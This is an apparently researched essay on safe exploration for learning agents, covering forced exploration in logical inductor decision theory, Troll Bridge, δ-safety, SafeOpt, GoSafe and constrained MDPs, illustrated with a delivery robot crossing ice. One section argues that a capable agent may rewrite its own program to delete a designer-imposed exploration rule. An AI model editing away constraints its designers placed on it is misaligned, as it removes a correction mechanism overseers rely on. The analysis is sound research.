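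Each time this happens, the rich trader loses 99 cents on every contract it has sold. If it needs to sell ten contracts a round to keep the estimate down, it loses about $10 every hundred rounds, so a fortune of $1,000 lasts about 10,000 rounds. After that, the agent takes the 10 in about 99% of rounds.

This repair costs little when the worst outcome is getting $5 instead of $10. But Garrabrant warns that taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. *Musings on Exploration* lists three actions that an agent should not explore: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. Abram Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) adds that if there were a button that destroyed the world, an agent with forced exploration would eventually press it.

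The ε-greedy rule ignores the agent's beliefs, while Garrabrant's rule responds to them in the wrong direction. A good pilot is almost certain that it won't dive at the runway, and Garrabrant's rule makes it dive because of that near-certainty. The risk also grows with the number of ruinous actions available. If there are ten, and the agent takes each with a probability of one in ten thousand per decision, it will more likely than not take at least one of them within 700 decisions.

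### An explored action can differ from a chosen one

Garrabrant sees a larger problem with this repair. Exploration only shows what happens when the agent takes an action because the exploration rule requires it. That case can differ from one in which the agent takes the action because it has the highest expected utility, for instance in how well others can predict the action.

Garrabrant's example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people according to what it expects them to do. The agent again takes $5 or $10, but its utility is now

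(A + 100 · P(A = 5)) / 1000

where A is the amount it takes and P(A = 5) is the probability its own market gives to its taking the 5. Taking the 10 instead of the 5 adds 0.005, while being expected to take the 5 adds up to 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the utilities are as follows.

| What the market expects | Agent takes the 5 | Agent takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The 5, with probability 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
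| The 5, with probability 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

An agent that nearly always takes the 5 gets 0.104. In the rare rounds when it explores the 10, it gets 0.109, because the market can't predict the exploration. It learns that the 10 is better and switches. Once the market predicts this, the agent's utility falls to 0.011. When it explores the 5, it gets 0.006, so it doesn't switch back. Its estimates are correct for actions the market can't predict, but following them has reduced its utility by about nine tenths.

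The same thing could happen on the lake. Suppose the villagers lay planks over the weak spots on mornings when they expect the robot to cross. A planned crossing would be safe, but the villagers don't expect an exploratory one, so they lay no planks and the robot sinks and is destroyed. Even if the robot had survived, the result would be misleading, because it applies only to crossings that nobody expected.

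*Predictable Exploration* (2017) looks for a way to explore that others can foresee. But if the agent can foresee its exploration too, it again knows which action it will take, and its estimates for the other actions may be worthless. The post suggests making the decision with an earlier state of the market. The exploration still looks random from that state, but others who have computed for longer can predict it. However, the earlier market also contains less information. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out that the later market's prices will reflect whether the agent is about to explore, so the original problem returns in that market.

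If the robot's exploration were predictable, the villagers could lay their planks and bystanders could get out of the way. But the robot would still have to cross some lakes that no planks could make safe.

### Troll Bridge

In another decision problem, an agent gets a utility of 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing. But if it starts to cross because its exploration step is active, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

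An ordinary learner, which estimates each action's value from experience, sometimes has trouble with this. If its initial estimate for crossing is 0.3, it crosses only when it explores, gets 0 every time, and never learns that a deliberate crossing is safe. If its initial estimate is 0.8, it crosses by choice, gets 1, and keeps crossing. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes the failure in the first case as unfortunate but not very serious, because the outcome depends on the learner's initial beliefs.

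An agent that reasons logically about its own program can fail regardless of its initial beliefs. The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is 0", and suppose that the agent gives probability 1 to anything it has proved.

1. Suppose C is provable and the agent has found the proof.
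2. It then expects 0 from crossing and 0.5 from staying, so it won't cross by choice.
3. If it crosses anyway, its exploration step must be active, so the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is 0. This means that C is true.
4. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if C is provable, C is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove C, and it refuses to cross.

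The agent may cross safely many times before it finds this proof and stops. From then on it crosses only when it explores, and the troll's response matches the proof every time. The bridge would have been safe if the agent had chosen to cross without exploring, so exploration helps preserve the kind of error it was supposed to correct.

*Passing Troll Bridge* concludes that an agent probably fails if its market prices a statement at $1 as soon as someone proves it, and that the standard logical inductor may fail as well. The post proposes a modified market that limits how many shares a trader can move at once, and adds a rich trader whose bets keep the expected utility of crossing above 0.505. With this trader, the agent seems to keep crossing forever, though the troll still blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores. The post calls the solution "horribly hacky", leaves one step unproved,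 and predicts that the true solution won't use exploration steps.

This solution would be dangerous if the harm were irreversible. The rich trader would support crossing just as strongly if the bridge were rotten. It would stop only when it ran out of money, and by then the agent would already have crossed.

### Is the troll unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* opposes exploration steps but doesn't accept Troll Bridge as an argument against them, because a similar troll could defeat almost any method of exploring. If a learner adds a bonus for the information it expects to gain, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus is above some threshold. The post at first exempts Thompson sampling, but after a commenter objects, its author agrees that a troll could punish a version of it for crossing when crossing isn't its highest-ranked action. Even a person might fail if the troll reacted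 to the thought of doing something unusual to see what happens. The post concludes that no one should expect a learner to do well against such a troll, because it targets the ability to run randomised trials, which greatly helps in learning what causes what.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a notion of fairness that supports this reply. Under this notion, it is fair to punish agents for walking east, since they can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish them for the details of how they think or for being written in C++ instead of Python. The troll treats two identical crossings differently because different reasoning led to them.

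*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* agrees that the problem is unfair to ordinary learners but still counts the logical version as a real failure, because the agent would be fine if it crossed. This seems right, since in that version the agent's own reasoning stops it from crossing. But the failure is a reason to change how the agent reasons about actions it doesn't take, and is weak evidence against exploration in general. Calling the problem unfair also doesn't make exploration safe on a frozen lake, where thin ice breaks under the robot whatever its reason for crossing.

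### How separate rounds hide traps

The bridge is back at the start of each round, even if the troll blew it up in the previous one. Logical inductor decision theory usually gives each round its own utility, and the agent tries to maximise only the current round's utility. *Musings on Exploration* objects that this setup cannot model an irreversible trap, which requires a utility that accumulates over rounds.

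Suppose the robot falls through the ice and earns 0 instead of 0.9. It can make the next trip if the lake is shallow, but it never comes back from a deep lake. If each trip is scored separately, both accidents get the same score. A robot that drives onto thin ice on 1% of its trips then appears to lose 0.009 per trip. But if it had a thousand trips ahead of it, it would lose 900 from a single fall into the deep lake.

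Scoring each trip separately also leaves out the benefit of exploring, which is that testing a shortcut can help the agent choose better on later trips. An agent that maximises only the current trip's score will never give up utility to learn, so its designers have to force it to explore. The model also gives them no way to compare the value of exploring with the lasting harm it may do.

A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* argues that exploring early makes sense in a bandit with many rounds because the information is useful later. The commenter calls it "a hack" to explore in a one-shot problem only to make the agent's estimates well defined.

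*Musings on Exploration* would prefer the agent to consider its whole future and explore only when that is Bayes-optimal, as AIXI does.

### Would an agent remove its own exploration step?

An agent that considers its whole future and can edit its own program may have a reason to delete forced exploration. If the delivery robot has γ = 0.99 and thinks there is a 20% chance of thin ice, staying on the road is worth 90 and crossing the lake is worth 80. An ε-greedy rule that sends it across the lake on average once every 200 trips lowers the value of its future to about 87, so it gains about 3 by deleting the rule. If it thought the chance of thin ice was 5%, it would cross by choice and wouldn't need the rule. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that agents will delete their exploration steps for this reason as they become more capable. It also notes that AIXI, by its own probabilities, expects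 more from its usual policy than from the same policy with exploration added.

Deleting the rule removes a pointless danger if the robot's estimates are good. But if the robot is wrong about the ice, its false estimate makes the deletion look worthwhile, and it may be deleting the only thing that would have corrected that estimate. The dogmatic agent that expects hell if it disobeys would have an especially strong incentive to delete the rule. A designer therefore can't rely on forced exploration to correct a capable agent's false fears unless something prevents the agent from deleting the rule.

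One commenter on the post isn't convinced that agents would remove exploration, and argues that an agent would keep exploration if it recognised its usefulness. The commenter's main example is the "chicken rule" for agents that act on proofs, which says that if the agent proves it won't take an action, it must take that action. The rule never has to take effect, but it keeps the agent from being certain of its own choice, and without the rule the agent might be unable to reason about the alternatives.

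The commenter thinks the same may be true of exploration. The comparison is less convincing when the agent faces a trap, because keeping a rule that never takes effect does no harm, while the robot's rule does send it onto the ice.

Demski and colleagues study when agents want to keep their own design, a property they call tiling. They show that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, by maximising expected utility, never strictly prefers to modify itself if its environment is fair in their sense. Modifying itself could only change its behaviour, and it could already have chosen the new behaviour. This result doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep a forced exploration step, because an agent with such a step isn't following the policy it considers best and so may gain from modifying itself.

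### Learning from simpler agents

Another comment on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that a logical inductor learns mostly from exploration by similar but simpler agents. For example, an agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ can simulate one of size 10⁹⁹⁹ in the 5-and-10 problem and see what happens when the smaller agent takes the 10. Any particular agent might still explore disastrously, but few would. The post's author replies that learning from others wouldn't make the standard design explore any less, because it explores infinitely often regardless.

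The suggestion works well for the 5-and-10 problem, where the outcome can be calculated and a simulation can reproduce it exactly. In the lake example, a simulated robot is only as informative as the simulator is accurate, and if the simpler robots are real instead, some of them will sink.

Having few disasters is reassuring only if each one harms just the agent that causes it. If a million agents each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of taking an action that destroys everyone, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

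### Making exploration ever rarer

*Density Zero Exploration*, which credits its idea to Garrabrant, reduces the rate of exploration over time. The rate must approach zero so that the share of utility the agent loses also approaches zero. But the total amount of exploration must be infinite, or a rich trader could keep a good action looking bad without running out of money. A probability of 1/n on step n meets both requirements, while 2⁻ⁿ shrinks too fast to meet the second.

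As before, the 1/n schedule explores too little on steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a trader could bet against the good action on those steps alone. The post therefore requires exploration within every infinite set of steps that an efficient program can pick out. Each set X has a weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. On the kth step in X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. The overall exploration rate still approaches zero, but the exploration probabilities within each set add up to infinity.

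The guarantee can be extremely slow to take effect. If the powers of 2 have a weight of 0.001, the expected number of explorations from that weight alone reaches one only after about 10⁴³⁴ powers of 2.

*A Difficulty with Density Zero Exploration* identifies a problem in proving that the agent explores infinitely often. The natural proof supposes that the agent stops exploring while the market still prices exploration at about 1/n. A trader could then make unlimited money by selling shares in "the agent explores on step n", which contradicts the definition of a logical inductor.

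But if the trader learns very late whether the agent explored, its possible debts may grow without limit while it waits. If it waits for each result before selling again, it may trade too rarely to make much money. For example, if it can trade only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes at most about $2 by selling one share each time. According to an update to the post, this isn't really an issue if the agent gets good feedback on enough steps.

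Even with good feedback, density-zero exploration only postpones irreversible harm. Suppose an agent takes a ruinous action on step n with probability 1/n and has survived the first 99 steps. The probability of ruin reaches one half by step 198 and 99% by step 9,900. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges that an agent must never take an action that destroys all value forever, and that this requirement directly conflicts with the need for infinite exploration. Changing the exploration schedule can't resolve the conflict, just as it can't for the ε-greedy rule.

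### Doing without exploration steps

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a logical inductor design that doesn't need exploration steps. The agent has a finite list of models of its environment and can estimate the result of any strategy in each one. It rejects models that don't match what happens to it, picks the remaining model with the best estimated result, and follows the strategy that gives that result. Because the agent can estimate the results of actions it doesn't take, a rich trader can't keep the estimates for those actions low forever.

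The design fails if the list of models is infinite. Suppose a button gives a utility of 1 every time in one model, an electric shock first and a utility of 1 after that in the next, two shocks first in the next, and so on. However many shocks the agent has had, there is still a model in which the next press gives a utility of 1, so it keeps pressing. This optimism leads to the behaviour described by the theorem on trying everything, even without forced exploration. The design also optimises each choice separately, so it has no natural way to deal with traps.

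*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests letting the agent decide whether to explore based on how valuable it thinks the information is. Demski hopes to prove that such an agent learns successfully if it knows that no action is catastrophic. Ideally, the proof would show that the agent explores everything except the actions it considers too risky. The post leaves both questions open. Only the second result would apply to the lake, and even then a robot that wrongly believed the ice was thin might keep to the road forever.

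## Exploring only where the agent can return

Demski hoped for an agent that explores everything except the actions it considers too risky. Such an agent needs a definition of "too risky" that it can apply before it acts. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a definition based on whether the agent will still be able to return to where it started, regardless of reward.

### The probability of getting home

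The agent starts in a home state and follows an exploration policy until someone recalls it, at a time it can't predict. It then switches to a return policy, meant only to bring it home. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy succeeds with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both randomness in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. For example, a helicopter following a 0.98-safe policy should land safely at least 98 times in 100 when its operator ends the experiment.

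Suppose the delivery robot gives the ice a 20% chance of being thin. Driving onto the deep lake is then 0.8-safe, while driving onto the shallow lake is completely safe in this sense, because a tow truck always brings the robot back. Under the break-even rule, the acceptable risk depends on how much better the shortcut is than the road. Requiring δ-safety fixes the acceptable risk at 1 − δ. This test is cruder, but an agent that overestimates the reward won't accept a larger risk as a result.

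The value of δ can make a plan seem safer than it is. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the operator recalls the robot with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, a robot could plan to drive around safely for 500 steps and then into a lake. The operator has a 99.3% chance of recalling it before then, so the plan counts as 0.98-safe. Their algorithm also replans after every step and treats the current state as the new home. If each of fifty consecutive steps carried the full 2% risk that δ = 0.98 allows, the robot would have a 64% chance of getting stranded.

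An agent can also do harm and still return. A robot that leaks acid into the lake and drives back to the depot has returned if the state includes only its location. If the state also includes the condition of the water, the robot can never get back to its starting state, and the leak counts as irreversible. The definition therefore protects only what the designer includes in the state.

### Simpler definitions that fail

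Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three definitions that seem more natural.

One approach is to list the safe states and actions and forbid the rest. Suppose the robot's route includes a plank that drops it into a ravine on 2% of crossings. The robot has about a 96% chance of completing one round trip safely, but a 98% chance of falling if it attempts a hundred. Whether the plank is safe therefore depends on how often the policy uses it.

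δ-safety requires a single return policy that works across the worlds the agent considers possible. Requiring only that a way home exist in each of those worlds would not be enough, because the agent may not know which way to take. Suppose a robot slides into a valley with two exits. One leads home and the other over a cliff, and the robot can't tell which is which. A way home exists in either case, but the robot will choose the wrong exit half the time.

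Averaging the possible worlds and planning for the result can also overstate the chance of returning. Suppose a robot's only way home is a ferry that is equally likely to run every day or to have stopped for good. The robot's chance of getting home is 50%, however long it waits. In the average world, though, the ferry has a 50% chance of running each day, so a robot that waits ten days gets home with probability 99.9%.

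### A stricter test that a computer can carry out

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that checking for δ-safety is NP-hard. In rough outline, their proof imagines a robot whose way home leads through a series of fences with three gates each. Hidden switches control the gates, some of which open when their switch is on and others when it is off. The robot has some chance of getting home only if a combination of switch settings exists that opens a gate in every fence. Finding out whether such a combination exists is 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem.

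Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test that is easy to compute. The test still uses the average world but subtracts a penalty whenever the plan relies on a transition the agent is unsure about. They prove that the result is never higher than the true probability of getting home, so every plan that passes is δ-safe, although some δ-safe plans fail the test.

If the ferry is running with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q) for each day of waiting, and the estimated chance of getting home is 2q − 1. For q = 0.8 the estimate is 0.6, so the test doubles the estimated chance of being stranded from 0.2 to 0.4. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in one of their experiments.

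The computer first works out the best way back from every state. It then looks for the most informative exploration policy that keeps the penalised probability of return above δ. Both steps are linear programs, which it can solve efficiently.

They tested the method on a simulated rover, using real elevation data for a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The table shows how much each version reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

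| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and stopped learning, so even the strictest of these constraints more than doubled how much the rover learned. A constraint of 0.98 based on the average world did as badly as no constraint. The rover with the 0.70 constraint learned the most, but the table doesn't show whether that was worth the risk, because it doesn't count the loss of a rover that can't return.

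### Growing a certified safe region

The rover could assess ground it hadn't visited by observing it from a distance. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, estimates the safety of untested actions by assuming that safety doesn't change too quickly between similar actions.

If a test shows a safety margin of m, and the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant), then every point within a distance of m/L is also safe. The agent can measure the margin at one of these points and certify more points from there. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints at once and used it to tune the controller of a small quadrotor aircraft.

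Because measurements are noisy, SafeOpt estimates m cautiously, using the lower end of a confidence interval. The interval comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a whole function from scattered measurements and gives the uncertainty at each point. The algorithm chooses its next test from the certified points that might turn out to be the best and those that might certify new points if their own margin is as large as is plausible. Among these, it tests the point with the most uncertain estimate.

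The reachable safe set contains everything the agent could certify as safe by repeating these steps from its starting points. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the algorithm never tests an unsafe point and eventually finds a point about as good as the best in the reachable safe set. They point out that the best safe point overall may lie outside that set.

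### Sound ice that the robot can never certify

Suppose the robot can drive onto the lake from any point along the shore, with each point identified by its distance in metres from a pier. The amount the ice sags shows how much weight the ice could bear beyond the robot's own. This margin changes by at most 2 kilograms per metre of shore.

The margin is 40 kilograms from the pier to the 60-metre point. A warm current reduces it to zero at 80 metres, and the ice is too thin to carry the robot from there to 110 metres. The ice then gets stronger again, and the margin is 80 kilograms at 150 metres, where the best route to the village begins.

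1. The robot knows that the ice at the pier is safe. It measures a margin of 40 there, which certifies the next 40/2 = 20 metres.
2. Tests at 20 and 40 metres also show a margin of 40 and extend the certified stretch to 60 metres.
3. A test at 60 metres extends it to 80.
4. At 80 metres the margin is zero, so a test there certifies nothing new.

The robot can now deduce only that the margin at 150 metres is between −140 and +140 kilograms. If it expects thin ice there, it will never correct that estimate. If the route would earn 1 per trip instead of 0.9, the robot loses 0.1 on every trip. SafeOpt still meets its guarantee, because the route isn't in the reachable safe set.

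A correct certificate can't extend past even one metre of thin ice, because it covers every point between the tested point and the new one. The robot may be able to get past the thin ice by varying something else, such as the time of day. If the ice over the current is strong enough at dawn, the robot could certify a series of dawn crossings past the current and then work forward to later hours.

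Whether the robot should stay off the ice at 150 metres depends on numbers that SafeOpt doesn't use. If the robot had good reason to think the ice there was 99% likely to hold, and nobody else could be harmed, it should cross under the break-even rule. SafeOpt would rule out the crossing, however much the robot stood to gain, unless it could certify the ice to the required level of confidence.

### Testing without a certificate

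SafeOpt assumes the agent can't interrupt a test. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) points out that a robot can often be stopped before it fails. Its algorithm tries settings it hasn't certified as safe and switches to a backup controller if the robot is close to failing.

GoSafe first runs ordinary SafeOpt. It then starts the robot from many positions, using only settings already certified as safe, to learn which positions a backup controller can recover from. It tries uncertified settings only after this step. If the robot reaches the edge of the region it can recover from, the backup takes over. If a test finishes without the backup taking over, the setting becomes the starting point for a new certified region. The algorithm may retry an interrupted setting once it has learned to recover from more positions.

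Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe avoids failure with the same high probability as SafeOpt. It also finds the best safe setting overall, as long as that setting keeps the robot within the region from which it can recover.

One experiment tested GoSafe on a pole that a motorised arm has to keep balanced. GoSafe ran 20 tests in the first stage and 100 in the second before trying uncertified settings in the third. It had to interrupt most of the third-stage tests, but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better setting. The pole never fell. A method that allowed failures found a similar setting in 28 tests in one run and 18 in another, but dropped the pole 10 times in the first run and 7 in the second.

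GoSafe adds the risk that the backup may come too late. It needs to monitor the robot closely enough to intervene in time, and there must be some warning of the danger. The robot on the lake could drive out slowly at 150 metres and reverse if the ice started to sag, but this would not help if the ice broke without sagging. The share of thin ice that breaks without warning has the same effect as the share that the sledge fails to detect, so the same limits apply.

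### Certifying by hypothesis instead of distance

Kosoy's "expanding safety envelope" links actions through the agent's hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis has a list of actions that are safe if the hypothesis is true, meaning that they give up nothing in the long run. In every state, the list must include at least one optimal action.

The agent starts with actions that are safe under all its hypotheses and picks among them at random. Its observations rule out some of the hypotheses. The agent then certifies any action that is safe under all the remaining ones and repeats the process with the larger set.

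This method can get past the warm current. Suppose the robot's model allows for either a hard or a mild winter, with sound ice at 150 metres only after a hard one. The road passes a pond that freezes only in hard winters, and driving past it is safe either way. If the robot sees that the pond is frozen, it can rule out a mild winter and start crossing at 150 metres straight away.

An algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether this process will lead to an optimal policy, whereas deciding whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard in general. However, a single hypothesis is enough to rule out an action, so an agent that gives even a tiny probability to a world where every new action leads to hell will never certify anything new. Kosoy leaves open whether an algorithm can find the most probable set of hypotheses for which the method works, so that the agent can begin by assuming one of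 them is true.

She draws a more general rule from this: an agent should be optimistic when resolving an uncertainty would lose it little reward, and pessimistic when it would lose a lot. R-MAX is optimistic in both cases. Under Kosoy's rule, the robot would try the shallow lake and stay off the deep one. She presents the rule only as a possible approximation to Bayes-optimal behaviour, and the two can differ. If the reward for taking the road were only 0.2 per trip, a Bayes-optimal robot would cross the deep lake even with a 70% chance of thin ice.

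Kosoy would also apply the rule to "quasi-traps", mistakes that the agent can undo only slowly. Standard regret bounds depend on the worst possible mistake, even if a sensible agent would never make it. She expects that treating quasi-traps almost like traps could give an agent much better guarantees.

### How far safe exploration can reach

As an agent learns more about its environment, it can safely explore more of it, and this exploration teaches it more. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies where this process ends.

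The agent starts with an uncertain model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of states and actions within which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever possible next state occurs. The algorithm repeats two steps.

1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It explores the whole zone and records what each action there really does. It then uses a smoothness bound to rule out some of the possible results of actions outside the zone.

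The zone can only grow and the model can only become more precise. The process ends when neither changes any further, a state Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration. The final zone may be smaller than the one the agent could use if it knew the environment perfectly. As on the lake, there may also be separate safe zones that the agent can reach only if someone restarts it there.

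Yang and colleagues also prove that some form of continuity is necessary. If the agent could learn nothing about actions outside the zone from observations inside it, the zone could never grow.

Applying the smoothness bound fully is NP-hard. A possible result can stay in the model only if it belongs to at least one complete description of the environment that satisfies the bound everywhere, and the number of possible descriptions is enormous. The practical version of the algorithm uses a simpler check that rules out fewer possibilities, so it may stop exploring too early.

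It never violated a safety constraint in three simulated tasks. In a simple position and speed control problem, it explored the entire zone that would be safe with perfect knowledge in 8 rounds. It explored 96% of that zone in 10 rounds with a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, but only 52% in 14 rounds with a pendulum. All three environments were deterministic and had a limited number of states. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the idea of growing safe sets to environments with randomness, but still assumes that L is known.

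### Cheaper certificates

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The paper's algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals for each square on a map. A new measurement changes only the totals of nearby squares, so an update takes the same time however many measurements the agent has made.

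A rover has to drive to a point before testing it, whereas SafeOpt can test any certified point directly. CoLSAFE-MDP therefore certifies a square only if the smoothness bound shows it is safe and the rover can both reach it from certified ground and get back. The safety guarantee covers every step with a chosen probability, whereas a limit on expected cost may allow some violations. The guarantee assumes that the rover knows exactly where each move leads, starts on safe ground and has a correct value for L.

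On a map of real Martian terrain, about a sixth of it too steep to be safe, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations. An earlier algorithm based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 squares and the earlier one 674. But the map they describe has only 1,600 squares (40 by 40), so that comparison is unreliable.

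The faster method needs more measurements, and its guarantee about reward is loose. A weighted average blurs differences between neighbouring squares, and more data can't remove that error. With the settings in the experiments, the guarantee allows the final policy to fall short of the best one by at least 16, on a scale where a reward of 1 on every step is worth 100.

### The need for a safe starting point

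Moldovan and Abbeel's agent can work from probabilities alone, but methods that build certificates must start from something already known to be safe. Without it, the agent's first test is a gamble, like the choice between the two tunnels.

In robotics, this starting point is often a clumsy but reliable controller that engineers developed in a simulator or from their knowledge of the machine. A small starting region may not be enough. In Yang and colleagues' position-and-speed task, the agent knew exactly how the environment behaved in a region around the origin. When this region had a radius of 2, the agent explored the whole zone. With a radius of 1, it explored 0.44% of the zone before it stopped, and with no such region it explored 0.04%.

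The starting point must also stay safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove their guarantee for a version of SafeOpt in which the set of points certified as safe never shrinks. That works for a machine that doesn't change, but ice that the robot certified in January may be thin by March. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a partial solution, which is to include outside conditions such as the weather in the model. The robot can then treat cold and warm days as different situations, but the designer has to know which conditions matter.

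### The need for a smoothness bound

The other requirement is L, or a substitute for it. Suppose the robot at the lake is programmed with a margin that changes by at most 1 kilogram per metre, when the true figure is 2. A test at 60 metres then appears to show that the ice is safe as far as 100 metres, but the robot falls through somewhere beyond 80.

Overestimating L is safe but can stop exploration completely. Suppose the robot can drive onto the ice only at posts spaced 10 metres apart. If it assumes L is 4, a margin of 40 certifies 10 metres, exactly the distance to the next post, and the robot gets as far as 70 metres. If it assumes L is 5, the same margin certifies only 8 metres, so the robot never leaves the pier.

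Yang and colleagues found a similarly sharp threshold in the position-and-speed task, where the true value of L is 1.73.

| Assumed L | Share of the largest safe zone explored |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

Overestimating L by 10% did no harm, but overestimating it by 16% stopped the agent almost immediately. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until exploration gives a reasonable result, without going below the true value. However, the agent doesn't know the true value, and its certified zone keeps growing as the assumed L falls, even after L is too low to be safe.

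Most versions of SafeOpt also need a bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm, which measures how irregular the function is as a whole and is harder to interpret than L. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used rules of thumb for its confidence intervals, which voided the safety guarantee. The pendulum experiment for GoSafe did this too, using a fixed setting instead of the one in GoSafe's theorem. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that algorithms like SafeOpt can't currently be made reliably safe in practice if their safety depends on a bound on this norm.

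Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. Fiedler and colleagues designed LoSBO, a version that needs L but not the norm for safety. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, avoid a separate value for L, which they call difficult to tune, but their guarantee relies on a bound on the norm. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, allow for much less regular measurement noise, but they assume the norm is known. All three methods need a safe starting point.

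*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data. The algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses their norms to choose a bound that is probably high enough. It worked on a real inverted pendulum. The proof assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms.

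For the lake, this would mean generating many random patterns of ice that agree with the tests between the pier and the 60-metre point, which all showed the same margin of 40 kilograms. If these patterns rarely include anything like a warm current, the estimated bound will probably be too low, and the robot may drive onto thin ice that it has certified as safe.

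## Exploring under a limit on expected cost

A robot that certifies every metre of ice before driving on it may never reach the best route. Many designers therefore settle for a looser requirement. They give the agent a second signal besides its reward, called cost, and let it do anything that keeps its expected cost within a limit. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with such a limit. The agent looks for the policy π that

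maximises V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ C,

where V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the expected total reward and expected total cost of an episode under π. An episode is one run of the task, such as a day's deliveries, and the agent goes back to the start after each one.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach the village by the main street or by a track through the fields. On the main street it earns 10 a day, but each day there is a 5% chance of an accident that costs the villagers 100, so the expected cost is 5 a day. On the track it earns 6 a day with a 0.2% chance of the same accident, so the expected cost is 0.2 a day. If C is 1, the robot may use the track every day but not the main street.

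### What the limit permits

This limit allows a robot that causes the villagers a cost of exactly 1 every day. It also allows a robot that has a 1% chance each day of causing them a cost of 100 and otherwise causes none. Over a hundred days, the second robot has a 63% chance of causing at least one accident. A designer who cares about the difference can use a risk measure based on the tail of the cost distribution, or set a day's cost to 1 if there is any accident and 0 otherwise, so that C limits the probability of an accident.

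Each day in this model starts afresh, like the separate rounds in logical inductor decision theory, so the designer has to count all the later losses from a lasting harm as losses on the day of the accident.

The break-even rule weighs harm against reward, whereas a limit only caps the expected harm. If the robot counted the villagers' losses in full, the main street would be worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the track 6 − 0.2 = 5.8, so it would always take the track. A limit of 1 lets it use the main street on one day in six, because 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 5 = 1. The policy with the highest reward does this, causing as much expected harm as the limit allows.

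However, a limit protects better than the break-even rule against mistakes about reward. If the robot wrongly believed that the main street earned 1,000 a day, the break-even rule would send it there every day, but the limit would still hold it to one day in six. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for keeping the reward and cost signals separate, because an agent then can't reach a high reward through harmful behaviour.

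### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. The agent maximises

V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − C),

where λ is the price of one unit of cost and is never negative. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, write the problem as a search for a saddle point, where the policy makes this expression as large as possible and the price makes it as small as possible. In a simple version, the price changes after each episode by the rule

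λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − C)),

where η sets the size of the change. The price rises when the agent breaks the limit and falls when it stays below. The method is popular because, at any given price, the agent faces an ordinary MDP in which each reward is r − λc, and it can use any standard learning algorithm.

With η = 0.1 and a starting price of 0, the robot's first days go as follows. For simplicity, the price changes according to each day's expected cost.

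| Day | Price λ | Main street, 10 − 5λ | Track, 6 − 0.2λ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 6.00 | Main street |
| 2 | 0.40 | 8.00 | 5.92 | Main street |
| 3 | 0.80 | 6.00 | 5.84 | Main street |
| 4 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 5.76 | Track |
| 8 | 0.88 | 5.60 | 5.82 | Track |
| 9 | 0.80 | 6.00 | 5.84 | Main street |

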